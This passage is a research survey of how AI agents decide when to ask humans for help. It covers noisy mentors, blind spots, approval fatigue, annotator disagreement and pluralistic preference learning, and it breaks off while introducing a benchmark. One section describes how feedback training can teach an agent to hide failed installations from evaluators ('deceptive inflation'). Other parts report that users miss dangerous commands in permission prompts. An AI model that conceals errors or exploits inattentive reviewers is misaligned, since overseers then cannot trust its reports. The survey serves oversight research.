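If some policy in the class fits every answer, a learner that always sees the right action makes no more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension, however long it runs. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) cites a known result for the case where no policy fits every answer: the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best policy in the class can grow with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Over a million steps, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. The best policy also makes mistakes, perhaps at a constant rate. Plaut and colleagues point out that a limit of order $\sqrt{T}$ is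 too weak for their reward guarantee.

An agent can make more mistakes without creating more danger. If waiting and overtaking are equally safe, choosing the "wrong" one does no harm. But the limit on the number of questions also depends on the number of mistakes, so even harmless disagreement can undermine the proof that the agent will become self-sufficient. If one mentor's choice is dangerous, a single stored answer allows the agent to repeat it in every situation within $\delta$ of the original.

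*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) instead studies how to learn which experts to consult without querying all of them about every example. If some rule in the class makes no errors, the number of queries grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The paper deals with classification, where the system can continue to the next example after an error.

### Can the mentor be noisy or imperfect?

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) studies mentors who usually follow a good policy but sometimes take a random action instead. If this happens in 10% of steps, only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, of 100-step demonstrations contain no random actions. The researchers proved that the number of demonstrations needed by a learner who only watches may grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner acts and asks the mentor what to do in the situations it reaches,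 the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially.

In one experiment, a small language model had to learn to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher model that had a 20% chance of making a mistake at each step of its calculation. The small model reached perfect accuracy with the proposed method, but learned nothing with the comparison methods after more than a million interactions with the teacher.

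If the noise rate is unknown, the proof assumes that the mentor's intended action is more common than any particular wrong one. Relying on this assumption would be harmful in a blind spot. If 99.9% of the answers about large white vehicles are "drive on", the learner would treat "pull over" as noise and discard the only answer that reveals the danger. The theory also assumes that the learner can start again after each attempt, so it does not guarantee that the agent avoids catastrophe while learning.

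A mentor who is safe but not very skilled is less of a problem. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent eventually performs as well as possible, even though its mentor does not. The mentor must take only safe actions and sometimes take the best one. The proof also requires finitely many situations and finitely many hypotheses about how the world works.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) presents a method that still gives a guarantee when no available policy matches the expert exactly. The agent learns from an expert's demonstrations in one environment and from recordings of situations in another, which don't include the expert's actions. It compares its own policy with several others that fit the demonstrations, and hands over control as soon as one of them would act differently. In a blind spot, all of these policies might keep driving, so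 the agent would not hand over control.

The guarantee accounts for such failures through $\Delta$, the chance that even the best available policy departs from the expert at some point during a task. The limits on needless handovers in the first environment and on extra costs before a handover in the second both include a term proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta}$. If one drive in 100 includes an ambulance that the car cannot recognise, $\Delta$ is about 1% and $\sqrt{\Delta}$ is about 10%. A sensor that could distinguish ambulances from other white vehicles would reduce this term, but more demonstrations would not.

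## What if the person who answers is wrong?

The break-even rule assumed that the person always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the person's answer is wrong with probability $h$ and that the agent follows it anyway. Acting alone still costs $eL$ on average, where $e$ is the agent's chance of error and $L$ the cost of an error, but asking now costs $c + hL$. The agent should therefore ask only if

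$$(e-h)L > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad e > h + \frac{c}{L}.$$

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition to a model that can consult an expert. Consulting is worthwhile only if the expected improvement from switching to the expert's answer exceeds the penalty for consulting.

The agent from before has a 0.8% chance of error, and an error is as bad as 1,000 questions, so acting is as bad as 8 questions on average. If the person is wrong 1% of the time, asking is as bad as $1 + 10 = 11$ questions on average, so the agent does better to act. Higher stakes don't change this, because the threshold for asking never falls below the person's error rate $h$, however large $L$ gets. The threshold would fall towards zero only if the person were never wrong.

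Errors that the agent and the person share cancel out, because $e-h$ equals the chance that only the agent is wrong minus the chance that only the person is. If the passenger also mistakes the ambulance for a family car, the car that asked loses only the time the question took. Asking does harm when the person overrules an action that was right. A person who makes many mistakes can therefore still be a useful adviser if they are reliable where the agent is not.

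An agent can try to estimate how good its advisers are. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a model that predicts its accuracy with and without advice and picks the better option. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time alone, 90% with trustworthy advice and 50% with unreliable advice. It should then ask only if the chance of getting trustworthy advice is above 50%. In *Learning to Trust* (2025), the agent learns its adviser's reliability as it goes and receives a penalty for each question. In one of the test problems, the agent also has to stand still while it asks, and the target it is chasing keeps moving.

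### Two sets of blind spots

In their 2019 study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped the assumption of a perfect oracle. Their agent trains in a simulator with cars and trucks but no ambulances, and the researchers assume that it acts perfectly there. The person recognises ambulances but is uncomfortable among large trucks, so gives demonstrations only on roads without them. The real world has both. The method decides who should drive at each moment, in four steps:

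1. Imitate the person. The agent trains a model to predict the person's actions from all the features it can perceive, and keeps the features that the model uses. It then removes any that it can do without, one at a time, until a further removal would make the predictions worse. What remains are the useful features that the agent had learned to ignore.
2. Label the blind spots. In the simulator, a state counts as a blind spot of the person if the action that the imitation model predicts is much worse than the agent's. In the demonstrations, the agent looks for states where its own action differs from the predicted human one. If an ignored feature is present there, such as an ambulance, the state counts as a blind spot of the agent. If none is, the method blames the person.
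3. Estimate how common each kind of blind spot is in the real world.
4. Train one classifier for the agent's blind spots and one for the person's. The agent acts if its own probability of being in a blind spot is no higher than the person's. Otherwise the person takes over.

The first step has to discard two kinds of features. Some differ between the simulator and the road but don't affect how the agent should drive, such as the colour of the trees. Others duplicate information the agent already uses, as when a camera detects a car whose distance a proximity sensor has already measured.

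The third step is necessary because simulator data are plentiful and demonstrations are scarce, so a raw count would exaggerate the person's blind spots. Let $\alpha_a$, $\alpha_h$ and $\alpha_n$ be the shares of the real world in which the agent is blind, the person is blind, and neither is. The researchers assume that the simulator contains only the last two kinds of state, and the demonstrations only the first and the last. This gives three equations:

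$$\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n} = \text{share in simulator}, \quad \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\alpha_n} = \text{share in demonstrations}, \quad \alpha_a+\alpha_h+\alpha_n = 1.$$

If the person is blind in a third of the simulator states and the agent is blind in half of the demonstrated states, the solution is $\alpha_h = 0.2$, $\alpha_a = 0.4$ and $\alpha_n = 0.4$.

The researchers exclude states in which the agent and the person both have a blind spot, and these equations do not cover them. An ambulance in the middle of a group of trucks might create such a state. The fourth step would still give control to one of the two, even if both were likely to be wrong. It also assigns no penalty to asking questions, and uses the chance of being in a blind spot in place of the chance of an error.

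The second step can mislabel actions in the original ambulance problem. Suppose the car cannot perceive anything that sets an ambulance apart. If the person pulls over where the car would have driven on, and no ignored feature is present, the method records the person's correct action as a mistake and the car's as safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention a noisy feature that picks out 30% of ambulances, which would let the car hand over control for those. The labels would be reversed for the other 70%.

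### How well did the hand-off work?

The researchers tested the method on a new version of Catcher and on a simulated three-lane motorway. In both, the "person" was a program that had learned to play in a restricted version of the world. In Catcher, the agent had trained only on small fruit, red or blue, and the person had seen only blue fruit, large or small. The agent therefore had a blind spot for large blue fruit, and the person had one for small red fruit. On the motorway, the agent had a blind spot near ambulances, and the person had one near trucks.

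In both games, the hand-off earned almost as much reward as an "optimal" hand-off policy, which had learned by trial and error in the real-world version whether to use the agent or the person. The agent or the person alone earned far less. This held as the researchers varied the share of the agent's blind spots. On the motorway, though, all rewards fell as ambulances became more common, because sometimes no safe move was left.

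The choice of features was essential. The trees on the motorway were green in the simulator and red in the real world. When the researchers skipped the first step and kept every feature, the classifier associated red trees with the agent's blind spots. Because every real-world state had red trees, the person always had control and the system did no better than the person alone.

The researchers then made the simulated driver also choose wrong actions at random. The hand-off earned less reward than before, but it held up better than the baselines and beat the "optimal" policy, which had learned with a driver who made no random errors. It did so because the second step treats unexplained mismatches as the person's errors. This raises the person's estimated risk in ordinary situations, so the agent keeps control there.

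### People miss what they rarely see

Real people's errors depend on how often there is something to find, so they are neither purely random nor fixed to one kind of situation. When targets are rarer, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and it appears in radiology and airport baggage screening.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, first reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because more than half of the individual answers about cancerous cells were wrong. Unlike the labels for large white vehicles, the votes in each majority all concerned the same image.

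The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images for prizes. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. A third of the images users saw were test images with known answers, and after each one users learned whether they had been right. The researchers varied the share of test images that showed cancerous cells (20% or 50%) and whether users answered yes or no or gave a probability.

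When 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When 50% did, users missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the images they had to label were the same. Asking for probabilities helped once the researchers averaged nine answers per image. In the 20% condition, averaging yes-or-no answers left 28% of the cancerous cells undetected, and averaging probabilities left considerably fewer.

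The largest improvement came from correcting the averages afterwards. The researchers used the test images to fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

Applying this correction to each user's answers separately made the averages worse, and they then missed about 55% of the cancerous images. But the averages were consistently too low. Among images with an average between 29% and 43%, for instance, about three quarters were cancerous. A second correction, applied to the averages, raised many of these above 50% and cut the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

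These results affect an agent that learns from people in two ways. First, the agent needs more labels to discover an error that people sometimes overlook. If one large white vehicle in ten is an ambulance and the supervisor overlooks half of the ambulances, the chance that a label is "unacceptable" falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The agent then needs 59 labels instead of 29 for a 95% chance of at least one "unacceptable" label.

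The second effect is on the answers the agent gets. An agent with a low asking threshold asks about many harmless situations, so real dangers make up a smaller share of its questions and the person becomes more likely to miss them. The error rate $h$ therefore depends partly on the agent's threshold. A fleet operator could mix recordings of known ambulances into the questions to match the balance of the test images, but this would add work and cause more false alarms.

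### How often do people approve without checking?

Coding agents put their users in a similar position. The agent asks permission to run each command, and almost every command is harmless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands probably deserve approval. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

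In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

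The asking rule shows what such a rate does to the value of a question. If a person never refuses a safe action but catches only a share $q$ of the dangerous ones, then $h = (1-q)e$ and the rule becomes

$$e > \frac{c}{qL}.$$

If an error is as bad as 1,000 questions, an agent should ask a perfect reviewer when its chance of error is above 0.1%. This threshold rises to 0.7% for the average tester and 2% for a tester who has already answered 50 requests. An agent with a 0.8% chance of error should therefore ask the average tester but not the one who has answered 50 requests, because that tester's answer would prevent less harm than the question causes.

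Asking people fewer questions doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven excessive actions. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. The comparison is imperfect because this group saw only the actions that their rules referred back to them, and Yan recruited some of its members later. Some approvals may reflect what people wanted. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight,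 but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to 9%, so some users may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

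An agent that learns from feedback treats each approval as an "acceptable" label. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that systems which predict future permissions from past ones could mistake repeated approval for trust. An agent trained on such approvals would become more confident about actions that nobody had checked.

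People notice an agent's errors more readily when those errors cause visible failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily identified the faulty work when the defect made the checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

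### When the person sees less than the agent

The definition of a blind spot assumes that the person can see the underlying state. But the agent often sees more than the person does, for example when it has read hundreds of files and the person reads a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour and the agent learns to produce what they prefer.

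In one of their examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that depends on it. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and loses $5+r$ points, where $r$ is the penalty for hiding the failure.

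A log that shows the driver but doesn't mention CUDA has two explanations. Either the agent never tried to install CUDA, which is worth 1 point, or it hid a failure, which is worth $1-(5+r)$. If the evaluator gives the second explanation a probability of $s$, the log looks worth $1 - s(5+r)$ points. An openly reported failure is worth $1-5$, or $-4$. Hiding the failure therefore looks better whenever

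$$s < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 5$, training teaches the agent to hide errors unless the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least 50%. With $r = 0$, the agent learns to hide errors unless the evaluator is certain there is a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent earns better feedback by leading evaluators to overestimate its results. Suspicion among evaluators causes the opposite fault, *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real value to make its work look good. An evaluator who doubts that a silent installation succeeded will favour an agent that prints a long log, even if nobody wants to read it. The researchers proved that if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these faults must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look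 best.

Blind-spot detection would not catch the hidden failure, because an evaluator who sees nothing wrong never objects.

One remedy is to account for the evaluator's limited view during training. In four test cases where the standard method failed, this led to the best policy in three, though the researchers acknowledge that one of those was luck. The remedy requires knowing what evaluators believe when they see a given log, and even that may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback on such logs can reveal whether it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the model of the person's preferences only on what the person saw. This simpler version is for cases where the agent understands the observations no better than the person does.

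*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have experienced the outcome, because they are less uncertain about the past than about the future and so harder to mislead. But evaluators' expectations can distort their judgements even of behaviour they have fully seen. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Someone who assumes the agent is highly skilled may approve a risky shortcut that it cannot complete.

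Asking can make things worse even if the person never makes a mistake and there is no penalty for asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent with a program for deleting files. The program works on only one version of the operating system, either the old or the new. Only the agent knows which one, and only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

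| | Program for old version | Program for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs new version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which earns 1 point on average. If the agent runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new program, the average rises to 1.75. The person is perfectly rational in both cases, but their yes or no answer does not reflect what the agent knows.

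Garber and colleagues construct cases where giving the person somewhat more information means the agent should ask less often. But if the agent can pass on everything it observes, the person can make every decision without loss. Here the agent would only have to say which version the program suits, and the average would rise to 2.

Real permission requests often omit this kind of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, they had approved a request that showed the command but not its effect on their files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

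## What if people disagree about what is correct?

Supervisors can give conflicting labels even when they are all careful and see everything. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist with one metre to spare. Two supervisors watch the recording and agree about the gap, the speed and the traffic, but one calls the manoeuvre acceptable and the other does not. They have different standards, and watching the recording again won't change that. If they had disagreed about a large white vehicle because one of them missed its flashing lights, pointing out the lights would probably have settled it.

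### Which disagreements can discussion settle?

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had 316 online workers classify short texts and then discuss the cases they disagreed on. One task was to judge whether a product review was sarcastic. The other was to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, using a written definition of what counted. Before the discussion, 49% of workers on the location task expected missing context to cause disagreement, compared with 4% on the sarcasm task.

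Afterwards, each worker could choose either class or declare the case irresolvable. The odds that a group agreed were about nine times lower if all its members called the case subjective than if none did. The odds were about four times lower if all members blamed a vague definition, or if all blamed contradictory evidence. The workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Groups also agreed less often when everyone had written about the same amount, which suggests that some agreements came from one person giving up.

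Disagreements caused by vague definitions are hard to classify, because resolving them takes a decision as well as information. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. For each rater, the researchers fitted a short list of rules that reproduced the rater's labels, and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe because the *user* wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better training would fix that mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions didn't clearly cover. A developer could rewrite the instructions, but would have to decide which standard to set.

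### How a minority view turns into an error rate

Dawid-Skene assumes that every situation has one true class, so it treats a lasting difference in standards as error. Suppose ten supervisors label the same 100 recordings. All ten approve of 60 and object to another 20. In the remaining 20, the car passes close to a cyclist, and seven supervisors always approve while the other three always object.

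The original version of the method, with a separate error table for each person, gives a probability of nearly 1 that all 20 close passes are acceptable. It estimates that the seven people make no mistakes and that the three have a false-alarm rate of 25%, because they objected to 20 of the 80 recordings it classifies as acceptable. It then gives the three people's objections less weight even in situations without cyclists.

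If three people independently raised false alarms 25% of the time, all three would object to the same acceptable recording only 1.6% of the time, or about once in 80 recordings. Here they did so 20 times. This rules out independent mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the three hold a different value, since they could also share a misunderstanding.

The blind-spot work uses one shared table for all labels, so three objections in ten look the same whether people disagree or a hidden danger is present in 30% of encounters. At the rates used earlier, the agent would put the chance of a blind spot at 86% in both cases. If people disagree, an engineer might look for a missing feature that does not exist.

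Minority labels are often not careless mistakes. For *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert checked 100 contested posts from each of two datasets and found that most of the disagreements reflected views that someone could explain and justify. This is one expert's judgement, but it supports the warning in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) that giving less weight to people who often disagree with the majority can marginalise them even more than a plain majority vote does.

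### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the general problem of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data the model learns from. Hidden context can be a fact about the world, such as whether a white vehicle is an ambulance, so state representation noise is one example. It can also be the identity of the person giving the feedback.

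Their theory concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. For chatbots, this uses a *reward model*, which learns a score $u$ for each answer from people's choices between pairs of answers. The training assumes that people choose answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}.$$

If people want different things, no single set of scores may fit their choices, but the training produces one anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, these scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against another option. With $m$ options, and with $p(a,b)$ as the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$, it is

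$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b).$$

(The paper's own formula also counts each option as tying with itself, which does not change the ranking.)

Suppose a robotaxi learns where to stop at a clinic from passengers' choices among three places. It doesn't know which passengers use a wheelchair.

| Stopping place | Value to most passengers (90%) | Value to wheelchair users (10%) | Average value | Borda count |
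|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main door, up a flight of steps | 10 | −100 | −1 | 0.90 |
| Side entrance with a ramp | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.55 |
| Car park | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 |

The main door has the highest Borda count because it wins 90% of its comparisons with each of the other places. It also has the lowest average value, because it leaves wheelchair users stranded at the bottom of the steps. Changing the −100 to −1,000,000 would not change the Borda count, since a comparison records which place a passenger prefers but not how strongly.

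The side entrance wins if wheelchair users make up more than a third of passengers. If the car park were not on the list, they would have to make up more than half, so the result can depend on whether the list includes a place that nobody ranks first.

Passengers could also exploit the rule. If 40% of them used wheelchairs, the side entrance would win if everyone answered honestly. But the other 60% could make the main door win by pretending to prefer the car park to the side entrance. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback to chatbots have a similar incentive to misreport what they want.

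They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking matches that ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, but in this example a wheelchair changes the value of only one place. Ranking by average value also requires putting different people's gains and losses on one scale, and it gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers say could be quite dangerous.

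### Predicting a spread of scores

The researchers' remedy is *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of possible scores for each option. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each option, so that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

fits people's choices as well as possible. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide spread suggests that hidden context strongly affects how people value the option, and more data of the same kind will not necessarily narrow it.

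A developer can make the agent cautious by having it rank options by a low score in each range instead of the mean. The researchers used the score that an option has only a 1% chance of falling below. If the taxi's predicted ranges matched the table above, this score would be −100 for the main door and 8 for the side entrance, so the taxi would choose the side entrance.

The 2023 experiment tested the idea on harmful requests. It used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained models on both halves without labels showing which instruction the raters had followed, so that instruction was the hidden context. They then used prompts written to trick chatbots, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one, and counted how often a model scored the harmful answer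 higher.

| Training data | Type of score | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious ranking, the two distributional models preferred the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, worse than the single score. The improvement therefore came from using the spread to avoid risk. The experiment tested how models scored ready-made answers, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores. The test case was also favourable, with just two instructions in equal shares.

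Ordinary disagreements were harder to predict. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the version with a mean and deviation on two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Its AUC for recognising pairs on which raters were strongly split was 0.55 on one dataset and 0.57 on the other, where guessing gives 0.5. It also predicted individual preferences less accurately than a standard reward model (53% against 66%, and 57% against 68%). A version that also learned from ties and the strength of each preference matched the standard model's accuracy, but its AUC rose only to 0.62 and 0.58.

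### How much disagreement follows a pattern?

Researchers need many labels per item to tell a pattern from chance. *DICES Dataset* (2023) therefore presented more than 2.5 million safety ratings from raters with varied backgrounds, covering only 1,340 chatbot conversations. According to the paper, separating sincere differences from rater error and poor task design needs more work. Oesterling and colleagues later used part of this dataset to identify the misunderstandings described above. They also found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some conversations that the overall majority had labelled safe.

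Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% and 24% of pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. They also examined samples of these disagreements by hand and found that length played a part in 38% of them in one dataset and 44% in the other, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Many of these disagreements are systematic, but a user could settle them by asking for a short answer.

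Cultural differences strongly affect how people rate a few items but have little effect on most. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets of safety ratings with a model that separates the effects of the item, the individual rater and the rater's background. In six of the datasets, knowing a rater's cultural zone improved the model's predictions even after accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. But on average, cultural zone explained only about 5% of the remaining variation between raters.

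The researchers then sorted countries into four groups by their values and looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of the items in most datasets. For example, all five raters from one group marked an angry comment about the Catholic Church as harmful, and none of the eight from another did. The 10% estimate is rough because some groups had as few as three raters per item. When the researchers required a probability of 70% instead of 50%, the share fell to about 3%.

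*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also reports that demographics generally had small effects on how raters labelled posts about US elections. The strongest association, 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, was between raters' political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation.

Experts also disagree about what is correct. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute training session, then asked them to rate 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning attention disorders, where the stakes were lower.

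The study's three psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot made its limits clear. One gave 92% of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't present itself as therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist's scores averaged 2.1 and the second's averaged 3.8. A score halfway between these averages would match neither psychiatrist's standard, and more ratings from the same two people would not bring the averages closer. With so few psychiatrists, the study can show that such splits exist but not how common they are.

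### What can an agent do about a lasting split?

Developers usually **follow the majority**, according to Oesterling and colleagues. This gives everyone's view the same weight, satisfies more people than it disappoints, and prevents a few people with extreme views from deciding for the rest. But *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that it silences minorities on subjective questions such as safety, where there may be no universal truth. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) adds that a model's decisions affect some people more than others. At the clinic, for example, following the majority sends some people to steps they can't climb.

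Another option is to protect the people with the most to lose. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that an agent treats content as unsafe if any group finds it harmful. The cautious ranking in distributional preference learning has a similar effect. This makes sense when one side risks an injury and the other a short detour. But objections add up. If each of ten groups objected to a different 5% of answers, the agent would have to withhold half of them. Caution can also do harm. One of the psychiatrists pointed out that a "safe" response can be so cold that a person in crisis closes the chat and doesn't try again.

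An agent can adapt to the person it is serving. For example, a taxi can stop at the ramp for passengers who use wheelchairs and at the door for everyone else. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approach *steerable* pluralism. The review distinguishes it from *Overton* pluralism, which presents a range of reasonable views, and *distributional* pluralism, which reproduces how common each view is in a population. A car passing a cyclist can't present several views as a chatbot can, because it has to choose one gap to leave.

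Adapting works well if the agent knows the person's needs, but less well if it guesses them from the person's group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies slurs that communities have reclaimed, warns that comparing insiders with outsiders misses differences within identity groups. Saakyan and colleagues' figure of 5% also supports this, and they warn of stereotyping and loss of privacy. Adapting also doesn't help when one action affects several people. For example, the passenger may want to overtake, but the cyclist bears most of the danger.

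**The agent can ask whoever is responsible for the decision.** *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that competing interests call for better ways to settle conflicts, distribute authority and hold people accountable. In the cyclist example, the responsible party might be a regulator or the company that runs the car. Deferring to them gives the agent one consistent rule and makes someone answerable for it, but the person in charge can still choose badly. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) separates authority from good aims, because an authorised representative can decide against people's interests and a well-meaning controller may have no authority.

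Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested whether three language models would leave such a choice to their users. Each model saw two people's ratings of five options and had to recommend one option for both. In one case, the two people rated option C 1 and 9, and both rated option D 4. C had the higher total, but D was better for the less satisfied person. Du used 1,200 cases in which choosing the highest total and choosing what was best for the less satisfied person favoured different options.

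When the users said nothing about who should decide, the models recommended an option without asking in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users said they wanted to make the trade-off themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked. When the users left the choice to the model, all three models always recommended an option, but they did not consistently apply the same rule. In the cases with artificial ratings, one model picked the option with the highest total 53% of the time and another did so 81% of the time. The cases involved only two people and explicit numbers, so real conflicts could turn out differently.

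### Why another label does not help

Suppose 70% of supervisors accept the close pass and 30% do not. After ten labels from randomly chosen supervisors, the agent's estimate of this split has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, which falls to about 3 points after 1,000 labels. The extra labels measure the disagreement more precisely but don't determine whether the agent should overtake.

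The break-even rule can't resolve the disagreement either, because it depends on the agent's chance of error $e$. If the agent overtakes, $e$ is 0 by the majority's standard and 1 by the minority's, so someone has to choose a standard before the rule can be used. If the agent instead asks whichever supervisor is free, it will overtake in 70% of cases and wait in the rest, depending on who answers.

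What the agent should ask depends on why the labels conflict. Chen and Zhang (2023) propose measuring ambiguity and disagreement separately. Their process collects more context for ambiguous cases and sends cases with more disagreement to a discussion that produces new guidelines. A driving agent could do something similar if it recorded who gave each label. When the conflicting labels come from different encounters, it can show both recordings to the same people. If they approve of one and object to the other, the encounters probably differ in something the agent can't perceive, and it should ask what differs. If some people object to both recordings and the rest approve of both, the agent should ask who sets the standard.

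At the clinic, the agent should ask the passenger "Do you need step-free access?", because the answer determines the right place to stop for that passenger. In the cyclist case, it should ask the company or regulator for the smallest gap a car may leave. It needs to ask this only once, because an answer such as 1.5 metres applies to every later encounter with a bicycle.

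## Do language-model agents ask at the right moments?

An agent built on a language model can ask questions in plain language, so in principle it can ask for exactly the fact it lacks. In 2026, several research groups tested how well such agents do this when they write software, query databases or make plans. Most of the tests measure whether an agent notices that its instructions are incomplete, which is a different skill from estimating its errors from people's past reactions.

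### Tasks with pieces missing

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks that strong models could already solve and put gaps in the instructions. Half of the tasks are software repairs and half are database queries. They contain 1,131 gaps, or about four per task, of three kinds:

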